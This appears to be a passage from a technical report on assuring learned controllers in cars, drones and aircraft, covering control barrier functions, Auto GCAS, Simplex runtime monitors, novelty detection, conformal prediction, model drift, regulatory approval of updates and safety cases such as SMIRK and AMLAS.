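A control barrier function is one way to define which commands are allowed. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. A command is allowed if

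rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0

where α(h) is zero at the edge and grows with h. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the system never leaves the set.

For the car, ignoring the delay, h = d − v²/12. With α(h) = 0.5h and a speed of 20 m/s, the inequality gives the highest acceleration the car may use.

| Distance to obstacle (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
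|---|---|---|
| 73.3 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 26.7 | −2 |
| 46.7 | 13.3 | −4 |
| 33.3 | 0 | −6 |

If the learned controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 60 metres, the filter brakes at 2 m/s² instead. With α(h) = h, the car could hold 20 m/s until it was 53.3 metres away, but it would then have to brake harder.

The inequality is useful only if the car can satisfy it. At the edge, it requires braking at 6 m/s², so if worn brakes could manage only 5 m/s², the filter would have no allowed command. Finding a function h that avoids this problem is the hard part of the method, especially for systems with many variables.

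### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft have used runtime assurance for more than a decade, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the F-16 in 2014. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

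In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The two counts probably come from different dates. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The F-35 began receiving the system in 2019, and it will eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s.

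The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. If that means it fails in 2% of the cases where a pilot needs it, it reduces the risk by a factor of 50, which corresponds to safety integrity level 1. An aircraft that would otherwise hit the ground once in 100,000 flight hours would do so once in 5 million. That is a large benefit for fighter pilots, but the rate is still 200 times the limit for an airliner, which is one in a billion hours.

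False alarms were a major concern during development of the ground-collision-avoidance system. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers had pilots dive at the ground and recover when they felt they had to, then set the system to act later than an alert pilot would. It intervenes with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

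Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a simple fallback can save lives in service. But its monitor's task is unusually easy because terrain doesn't move and the aircraft carries a map of it, while a car's monitor has to detect obstacles that aren't on any map.

A newer system has tested gradual intervention on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that learned agents flew in mock dogfights. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the pilot's command with that of a fallback, which makes a level 180-degree turn:

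command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from its limits and rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable set. During five flights in September 2024, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The system completed all 14 tests. Acceleration exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the system used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. The system also intervened higher above the altitude floor than necessary. It is designed to supervise learned controllers as well, but these flights tested it only with a human pilot.

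### A standard for unmanned aircraft

ASTM's standard F3269 covers runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft. The first edition used the Simplex pattern, and according to Hobbs and colleagues the second also allows other kinds of filter. They see the standard as a near-term route to certification for controllers that existing rules cannot handle. Developers usually demonstrate safety mainly by verifying the monitor, switching logic and fallback, which can all be far simpler than the learned controller.

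F3269 allows several fallbacks, such as one each for terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones, but these can conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit a hillside and enter a no-fly zone, the switching logic may deal with the hillside first and let the aircraft cross the boundary. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

Engineers who follow the Simplex layout still have to show that the fallback will work when the learned controller fails. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, a 2026 position paper, lists what they need to analyse, including shared sensors, power supplies, processors, memory and timing. For example, a fallback gives no protection against a power failure that shuts down both controllers.

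### What the monitor can detect

The most serious shared weakness is usually perception. Suppose the pedestrian network supplies the distance d to both the learned controller and the monitor. If the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor calculates that the road is clear and lets the car continue. The barrier function does not help, because the filter applies it to the wrong distance.

One solution is to give the monitor a simpler detector of its own. An earlier design called Perception Simplex uses a conventional algorithm that groups laser measurements from a lidar into objects. Its developers can prove that it detects an object of height y at distance x whenever

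y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.3 metres. The algorithm is then certain to detect an object 1 metre tall within 35 metres, which allows the speed of 18.8 m/s calculated above. For an object only half a metre tall, the guaranteed range shrinks to 10 metres and the safe speed to about 9.3 m/s, or 33 km/h.

This detector can detect an object but cannot identify it. It also misses any hazard other than a solid object in the car's path. Waymo's cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and a monitor that checked only for obstacles might not have stopped them if the lane ahead was empty.

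### When the fallback causes the danger

An unnecessary emergency stop can cause a crash if a lorry is close behind. Suppose a monitor checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. It would stop the car needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each on the road for ten hours a day, would make about 1,400 needless stops a day. Raising the threshold for intervention reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more real hazards. The right balance depends on the machine. A lift door, for example, can reopen needlessly many times a day without doing much harm.

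Switching can also be a hazard. At the edge of the recoverable set, the fallback slows the car and the monitor hands control back to the learned controller, which speeds up until the fallback takes over again. The resulting jolts wear out equipment and could make the car skid on a slippery bend. Designers can prevent this by keeping the fallback in control until the system meets a separate condition for handing back control. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

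A fallback system can usually bring a car to a stop, but it has to keep an aeroplane flying. It can circle in clear airspace, but that is safe only until the fuel runs low. It then has to land the aircraft, which is much harder to do with a simple controller.

Even a well-timed intervention can leave the vehicle worse off later. A delivery drone, for example, could avoid every obstacle and then run out of battery over a road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters focus on collisions and other local hazards. It proposes also checking whether each high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

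### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

A monitor that has less information than the learned component will often intervene unnecessarily. For example, Perception Simplex may brake for a van parked in the next lane because its lidar detector has no information about lanes. The learned component has that information, but according to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026), certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using it because it is unverified. The paper works out when the monitor can use this information without losing its guarantee.

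Perception Simplex guarantees that the car will not hit an obstacle if obstacle detection is the only learned function that fails. To preserve this, Bansal and colleagues map which functions depend on which:

- The monitor may use a function, such as lane detection, if neither it nor obstacle detection depends on the other.
- It may not use anything that obstacle detection depends on, because one fault could then disable both the learned detector and the monitor.
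- It may not use anything that depends on obstacle detection, because this would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

The guarantee covers only cases in which obstacle detection fails and everything else, including lane detection, works. The proof is that the monitor receives correct lanes in these cases, so it still brakes for any obstacle in the car's own lane.

The new design loses some protection when both functions fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to a dangerous action, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle leads to one, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor.

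| Design | Probability of a dangerous action when both fail | If each f is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 75% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 50% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 62.5% |

Bansal and colleagues consider this acceptable because a car that cannot find its lane is unsafe anyway, like a car without brakes. That is reasonable for a large lane error. But a small, brief error that might otherwise have caused only a slight drift can stop the monitor from braking for a van that the network has also missed.

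How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together, which the paper does not estimate. Under the definition of independence, both can rely on the same camera or early processing. Low sun could therefore disable both at once, and the theorem does not cover that case.

The design was tested in a driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. Replaying the learned system's commands from a run on an empty road made it ignore a stationary obstacle. Each design had ten runs with the obstacle in the car's own lane and ten with it in the next lane.

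| Design | Own lane: collisions | Own lane: routes completed | Next lane: collisions | Next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

When the obstacle was in the next lane, the new monitor usually eased off the accelerator instead of making an emergency stop. The improvement from one completed route to seven is large for such a small test. The collision figures are much weaker evidence, because ten runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 26%, with 95% confidence. The case for safety therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions.

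One of those assumptions is that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. The guarantee could apply to a stopped lorry on a motorway, but not to a pedestrian who steps into the road. Bansal and colleagues also assume that the sensors work and that lane detection is correct.

When the monitor rejects a command, it can also send the obstacle's location to the learned system, which then tries again. In a second simulator, this allowed the car to complete its route in 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. The retry worked when the car began to change lanes before reaching the point where the monitor would have braked.

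### Keeping a foundation model out of direct control

A foundation model is a very large network that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. The driving models that use language are built on such networks. In October 2026 Zheng and colleagues proposed a way to use them in vehicles and drones without giving them direct control, called the Foundation Model Assurance Stack. It combines three kinds of engineering work, each of which supplies something to a Simplex layer that runs during operation:

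| Work before operation | What it supplies to the Simplex layer |
|---|---|
| System design | A readable description of the scene, with its uncertainties |
| Testing | Known failure conditions and thresholds for intervening |
| Formal verification | Safety limits and monitors that check them |

Suppose a drone must choose a landing site. The foundation model helps turn camera images into a description of flat surfaces, people and obstacles. Separate software applies explicit rules to this description to pick a site. If the drone starts to drift towards a person, a shield can block that movement. If the description becomes too uncertain to rely on, the switch hands control to a verified fallback that hovers or abandons the landing.

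Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The model can be as capable as its developers can make it, but its outputs affect the drone only while the monitor's conditions hold. They caution that an uncertainty threshold is an estimate and does not guarantee safety, even when it is based on tests showing where landings become unreliable.

End-to-end driving gives a single network both the capability and the authority, since it turns sensor data directly into a path. Engineers can still put a monitor around it. In Bansal and colleagues' first simulator, the learned system was an end-to-end model, and the monitor prevented every collision. But the model could not accept the location of an obstacle it had missed, so the monitor could only slow or stop the car. In the second simulator, the separate planner could use that location to steer around the obstacle. The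 Stack's readable stages offer the same advantage, though they may discard details that an end-to-end network would use.

The Simplex layer does not help when a pedestrian is missing from the scene description, because a monitor that relies on the same description cannot detect the omission. Detecting it requires a second source of data, such as the monitor's own lidar.

*GURU* (2026) extends the Simplex pattern to a hierarchy of learned agents. A rules engine stands between the agents and validated software, such as a program that predicts orbits or an algorithm that detects and avoids other aircraft. This design suits tasks for which engineers already have a validated method, but they have none for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image.

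## What happens when the inputs or the model change after approval?

An approval is based on tests of one version of a network on one set of inputs. In service, the network may receive a single input unlike any in that set, or operating conditions may change over months so that inputs increasingly differ from those tested. The developer may also replace the network with a new version. Switching to a fallback limits the harm only if something detects that the network has become unreliable.

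### Why a network can be confident and wrong

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several reasons why a network might misread a traffic sign. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may appear in too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the training images. The misreading looks the same in each case, but the remedy could be to restrict where the car drives, collect more images or change the training, depending on the cause.

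A network's confidence is a poor warning that an input is unlike its training data. Most classifiers divide 100% among the classes they were trained on. If those classes are "car", "pedestrian" and "lamp post", such a classifier has to label an overturned lorry as one of them.

Suppose a network separates pedestrians from lamp posts using a single measurement x, and its confidence in "pedestrian" is

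1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

In the training images, x lay between −1 and 1, so this confidence never exceeded 88%. A tarpaulin flapping on a scaffold now produces x = 5, which gives 99.995% confidence that it is a pedestrian, although no training image resembled it. The confidence measures how far the input is from the boundary between the two classes, and an input unlike the training data can be very far from that boundary. Adelard finds little evidence that such values match the probability of being right, and advises against relying on them in operation.

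### How detectors score novelty

A novelty detector instead gives each input a score for how unlike the training data it is, and rejects inputs that score above a threshold. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a simple detector of this kind on a runway-detection network, along with two other monitors:

- The operating-domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with written limits, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees.
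- The novelty monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-behaviour monitor reads the numbers in the network's last layer before the output. During training, it draws boxes around the values that accompanied correct detections. In operation, it rejects a result whose values fall outside every box.

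The test used 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were not in the training set. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them under a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway. The percentages in the table follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
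| Operating domain | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all the images, and the error rate among the rest fell by only 2.5 percentage points. The novelty monitor did little better than rejecting images at random, since it rejected 20% of the wrong results and 19% of the right ones.

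Ordinary images are a hard test for a novelty monitor because many of the network's errors occur on images that look normal, so Dario and colleagues also tested degraded images. In the heaviest fog, the monitor caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the correct results, which made the network almost unusable. That may be acceptable if fog is rare and the pilots have another way to land. Under a moderate blur like that of frosted glass, the network's error rate rose to 38.6% and the monitor missed 85% of the errors, probably because the blur hardly changed the four properties it measures.

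With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the model-behaviour monitor caught only 6% of those errors. The monitor takes its readings from inside the network, so noise that disrupts the network can disrupt the monitor too.

Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many usable images for safety-critical use. They deliberately chose simple methods, so better detectors may well improve on these figures.

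Another option is to check whether the outputs are consistent with each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a system that calculates the aircraft's position from several points on the runway and measures how much the points disagree. When the researchers moved the points at the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the disagreement separated these cases from normal ones. This check can still miss an error that shifts all the points together so that they form another plausible runway.

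### Conformal prediction

Every monitor needs a threshold, and engineers often choose one by trial and error. Conformal prediction sets it by a rule that comes with a statistical guarantee. Suppose engineers want to draw a circle around each predicted runway corner that contains the true corner 99% of the time. They can follow the procedure in Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*:

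1. Set aside 999 labelled images that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Score each one by the distance in pixels between the predicted corner and the true corner.
3. Sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 6 pixels.
4. In operation, draw a circle with a radius of 6 pixels around each predicted corner.

For n calibration cases and an error target α, the threshold is the score at position

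k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

which here is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. The reasoning is short. If the new image is no different in kind from the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990.

This argument does not depend on how the network works. An inaccurate network gets a larger circle, perhaps one too large to land by. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to runway detection, enlarging the network's predicted box by a calibrated margin.

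Like testing, the method needs more cases when the target is lower. A 1% target needs at least 99 calibration cases, because with fewer the score required by the formula would be beyond the end of the list. A target of one in a billion would need about a billion cases.

### What the guarantee assumes

The ranking argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data. Independent images from the same conditions are exchangeable, but an image taken in snow is not exchangeable with calibration images that were all taken in summer. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) notes that data collected over time routinely violate this assumption, and that a sudden shift can make a miss almost certain.

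Engineers can sometimes correct for a known change by giving some calibration cases more weight. If fog becomes twice as common, they can count the foggy images twice as heavily, but this doesn't help if none of the calibration images are foggy. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026) reports both outcomes for software that finds the part of a video matching a description. Between two data sets, reweighting fully restored the guarantee in one direction but not at all in the other.

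Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all inputs. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses that the guarantee gives no assurance about any specific input. If 5% of approaches are hazy, an overall miss rate of 1% could mean 0.5% in clear air and 10.5% in haze. The video software had a similar gap, with results that contained the right answer 87.9% of the time overall but 75.2% in one subgroup. Calibrating each situation separately, much as CUBICS estimates a failure rate for each, narrows the gap but needs enough cases from every situation.

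A 1% miss rate is also high for a system that makes many decisions. At ten frames a second, it amounts to 360 missed frames an hour. If the misses were isolated, the next frame would correct almost every one a tenth of a second later. But errors in successive frames often have the same cause, such as glare, so the 360 misses could also be 36 gaps of a full second, and at 50 km/h the car covers 14 metres in each.

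The calibration cases determine which kind of error the guarantee limits. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) calibrated a warning system on simulated flights that became unsafe, so its guarantee limits missed warnings. The system aims to alert a test pilot 0.25 seconds before the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. Over 500 test flights, its measured miss rate stayed below every target the researchers set. However, each calibration used only 50 unsafe flights, too few to support a target below about 2%. The 0.25-second warning is also roughly the time a person needs just to react.

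The same rule can set the threshold of a novelty detector, as in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). If engineers calibrate the detector on familiar inputs, the guarantee limits how often it flags familiar inputs as novel. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses, because engineers don't have a representative sample of inputs they haven't anticipated.

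### Slow drift

Drift is harder to notice than a strange image because each input can look normal. It can start when a lens gets scratched, a sensor mounting loosens and vibrates, or a city repaints its junctions. DNV's *AssuranceOps* gives the example of an autonomous ship that starts to visit new ports, where its cameras capture unfamiliar objects.

Winter can also lower a network's average performance by making darkness and fog more common, even if the network performs as well as before in each. Adelard therefore argues that the definition of the operating environment must include how often each kind of input occurs, as well as the limits on what may occur.

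The choice of training data can affect how sensitive a network is to drift. According to Adelard, a network trained mostly on data from the expected conditions may be more accurate at first, while one trained on more varied data may be less accurate but keep its accuracy for longer.

Concept shift is a kind of drift in which the correct answer changes but the inputs do not. If a country lowers the speed limit on streets without signs, those streets look the same, but a network that learned the old limit is now wrong on all of them. A monitor that examines only images cannot detect this, so someone has to read the new law and change the system.

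### How operators find out

An operating-domain monitor can record how often a vehicle approaches or crosses its written limits. If a car leaves its permitted visibility range twice a year in one city but twice a week in another, it probably needs a different approval for the second city. The monitor will not detect a scratched lens unless lens condition is one of the limits.

Operators can also compare this month's inputs with the training data, for example by tracking the average sharpness of the images. This detects changes in the inputs but doesn't show whether they affect performance. To measure performance directly, someone has to label inputs with the correct answers. Distinguishing a miss rate of 1.5% from the original 1% with reasonable confidence takes about 3,600 independent labelled pedestrians, and rarer failures take far more.

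Some predictions can soon be checked against what actually happened. If a network predicts where a cyclist will be in two seconds, the car can measure the error two seconds later. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses these errors to detect shifts in driving data. Its method accounts for the fact that good and bad predictions come in stretches.

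A standard way to detect such a change is to add up the excess error. Suppose the average error is normally 0.5 metres and rises to 1 metre after a shift. The monitor subtracts 0.75 metres from each error and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it goes negative. In normal conditions the total stays near zero. After the shift it grows by about 0.25 metres per prediction, so an alarm set at 5 metres sounds after about 20 predictions. An alarm set at 10 metres takes about 40 predictions but gives far fewer false alarms.

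An alarm is useful only if the operator has already decided how to respond. Smith Institute's *Model drift and sustaining trust in live operation* recommends numerical thresholds that trigger an investigation, retraining or suspension of the automated function. It warns of silent degradation, in which a system's confidence stays high while its reliability falls.

### Why retraining can break what worked

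Developers often release new software to correct a known fault, as Waymo did after its cars drove past stopped school buses. Each weight in a neural network affects the output for many images, so correcting one error can cause others.

Suppose a very simple detector reports a pedestrian when this score exceeds 1:

score = w × (upright shape) + 0.6 × (movement)

With w = 0.8, a person standing still has an upright shape of 1 and no movement, so she scores 0.8 and the detector misses her. Retraining raises w to 1.1, so she scores 1.1 and the detector finds her. But a lamp post with an upright shape of 0.95 now scores 1.05 instead of 0.76, so the car brakes for lamp posts. This side effect is easy to predict, but in a network with millions of weights, side effects may appear in scenes that have nothing obvious in common with the original fault.

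Adelard says developers cannot feasibly predict the effects of changing a model or its training data, and that even the order of the training data can significantly change the result. It concludes that any change to the data, the algorithm or the training process is likely to require complete revalidation of the model. Replacing a camera could also require revalidation, because the old images may no longer represent what the network receives.

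A new version of a model can make fewer errors overall and still introduce new ones. Suppose the old version was wrong on 200 of 10,000 test images and the new one is wrong on 150. The new version may have corrected 120 of the old errors and introduced 70 new ones. Those 70 images deserve the most attention, because they may show situations in which the fleet has driven safely for years.

Engineers can find out how much old evidence still applies by running both versions on the same recordings. If the versions disagree on a fraction d of inputs, then

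new error rate ≤ old error rate + d

People need to label only the inputs on which the versions disagree, which saves a lot of work. The inequality is less useful for demanding claims. It can show that the retrained model keeps an error rate of about one in 10 million only if the disagreement rate d is about that small, and retraining that corrects anything noticeable will usually change the output on a larger share of inputs.

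### Three ways to approve a new version

The strictest answer is full re-approval, in which the authority reviews each significant new version before anyone uses it. This has been the normal rule for American medical devices. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that, without a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), manufacturers need a new marketing submission each time they significantly modify a device. Full re-approval delays fixes, and in the meantime patients or passengers depend on a version with known faults.

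The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates those devices, also lets manufacturers get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what the plan should contain. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the contents as a description of the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

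Suppose a network marks possible bleeding on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining for a new model of scanner, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a fresh set of test scans. If it does, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. Training the network to find tumours as well would be outside the plan.

The FDA does not review the retrained version before hospitals use it, so its safety depends on the tests in the plan. Repeated attempts make any test set less reliable. If each slightly substandard version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, a developer who tries 20 such versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require new test scans for each one.

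For vehicles, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) relies on audits of the manufacturer's update process. It applies in countries where an authority approves each vehicle model before sale (type approval). The manufacturer must have an approved system for managing updates, including those that a workshop installs by cable. According to *UNECE R156*, a guide from the software company itemis, the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects the existing type approval or requires an extension. An identification number shows which software versions belong to the approved configuration.

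| Approach | What the authority reviews in advance | What goes through without new review |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-approval | Each significant new version | Only changes that do not count as significant |
| FDA change plan | The planned changes and the tests they must pass | Retrained versions that stay within the plan and pass |
| UN Regulation 156 | The vehicle type and the manufacturer's update process | Updates that the manufacturer finds do not affect the type approval |

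The UN approach suits ordinary software, because a manufacturer can show that a new radio menu doesn't affect the brakes. It is harder to apply to a retrained pedestrian-detection network, because the car may now brake for different things even though the braking code hasn't changed. A careful manufacturer would probably treat most such updates as affecting the approval, but one under time pressure has a reason to decide otherwise. The regulation sets requirements for the update process, not for how many test images the new network has to pass.

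An FDA-style plan seems better suited to learned components, because it sets the required performance before anyone knows how the new version performs. It works best for narrow changes that the developer can foresee, such as a new scanner. A carmaker that discovers a new kind of accident is unlikely to have a plan that covers it.

### Keeping the evidence up to date

None of these approaches by itself detects drift, which can make the evidence for an approved system out of date even if its software hasn't changed. DNV, a Norwegian company that sells assurance services, proposes linking each safety claim to its evidence and checking the links again whenever the model, the data or the operating conditions change. If the claim that the autonomous ship navigates safely in fog depends on a vision test, a new version of the vision model would automatically reopen that claim. Zheng and colleagues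 similarly want the written assumptions about each component to have version numbers and to be updated along with the model and its training data.

DNV says this can avoid costly recertification by confining new work to the affected modules. This is compatible with Adelard's view that a retrained network needs complete revalidation, provided the whole network is treated as one module. Engineers may be able to keep their evidence about the brakes and the fallback controller, but they have to repeat all the vision tests, including those that seem unrelated to the change.

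There is little official guidance on how to do this in service. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague or depends on processes led by developers and operators.

### Models that keep learning

If a model keeps learning in service, each update creates a new version that nobody has reviewed. If each of 4,000 cars learned from its own journeys, there would soon be 4,000 different networks, and test results from one would be little evidence of how the others behave. A car that spent six months in dry weather might also lose some of its ability to handle snow, and nobody would discover this until the car next drove in snow.

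This is why EASA's proposal bars safety-related systems from learning in operation. The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train before deployment, from "learning" AI, which adapts in use and is subject to extra monitoring and safety evaluation. The FDA's change control plans are less restrictive, and Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that they may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The manufacturer still has to specify the permitted changes beforehand.

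Developers can get much of the benefit of online learning by collecting data from the fleet, retraining one model offline and testing it before release. The fleet then adapts in weeks or months instead of minutes. Until the new version is ready, the operator can keep the vehicles out of conditions that the current model handles poorly.

Adelard would accept continuous learning where the system can tolerate anything the model might do. For example, a model could keep learning to adjust a valve if a mechanical stop limited how far the valve could open and every position within that limit was safe. But a random number generator would be equally safe there, so the developer would also have to show that the learned component performs better than a conventional controller.

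## How is the evidence assembled into a safety case?

Data records, test results, proofs and monitors each support a limited conclusion. A safety case joins them into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The idea spread in Britain after 1988, when a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Offshore operators now have to show that they have identified the major hazards and made the risks as low as reasonably practicable (Stroud, *Assurance Cases*, 2026). Most regulated British industries use safety cases, and new UN rules on automated driving require them.

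### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in its path". Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a test report, and the argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. The context defines where the claim applies. An assumption is a statement that the case relies on without proving it.

Stroud cites an international standard that separates valid arguments from sound ones. Suppose a safety case states that the test images include every kind of pedestrian the car will meet, and that the detector finds every kind in the images. The argument is valid because it follows from these premises that the detector finds every kind the car will meet. But if the images include nobody in a wheelchair, the first premise is false and the argument is unsound.

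### A small case for pedestrian detection

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete case for the learned part of an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a network decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A novelty monitor can then reject the image. In simplified form, the case runs as follows:

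1. **Claim:** the car brakes if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian.
2. **Context:** a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.
3. **Assumptions:** the radar detects the person, and the brakes work.
4. **Hazards:** the system misses a pedestrian, or it brakes for something else ("ghost braking"). The driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but has no chance to counteract ghost braking.
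5. **Requirements:** numerical limits on missed and false detections.
6. **Evidence:** records of the data, tests of the detector and its monitor, and tests of the whole braking system.

The simulator offered eight human figures. The developers used three for training and two for their own tests. Engineers from another company, who had not built the model, ran the final tests on the remaining three.

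| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made too many false detections, so the case depends on the monitor. But the monitor also rejected some correct detections of people, which added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 involved one figure, a construction worker. The three training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably rejected the worker as too different from the training data. A real car with this fault would often fail to brake for road workers.

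The last row has two limits because the published case contains both. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, while the results use a limit of 3%. With its monitor, the detector meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. The independent testers concluded that it met every requirement.

In the main tests of the whole system, the car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of those two, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. Both tests count as passes because the requirement is to start braking.

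### The weakest link

The weakest step is the one from the hazard to the numerical targets. Borg and colleagues took the 93% target from an example in published guidance and then checked that their system could reach it, rather than deriving it from how many missed pedestrians would be acceptable.

Under a 7% limit on missed images, the number of people the car misses depends on how the misses are distributed. If the car has 0.8 seconds to react and receives ten images a second, it gets eight chances to detect someone. If misses are independent, it would miss the person in all eight images about once in 1.7 billion encounters (0.07⁸). If the misses always affect the same people, it would miss 7 people in 100. The construction worker example suggests that misses do cluster in this way.

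The evidence about ghost braking would be just as weak on a real road. Nothing appears in the simulator unless someone scripts it, so the engineers tested for false alarms with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. Those tests provide little evidence about how the system would respond to shadows, statues or a coat on a fence. Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and warn against using the system in a real vehicle.

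### What AMLAS adds at each stage

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, the University of York's method. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) first set out the method. The journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), uses a stop-sign detector as a worked example.

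| Stage | What it adds to the case | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall on the component | Detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 m |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements as measurable properties of a model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Evidence that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs not used in Britain; add synthetic heavy rain |
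| 4. Learning | Reasons for choosing this model and these settings | Compare missed and false signs among models that pass |
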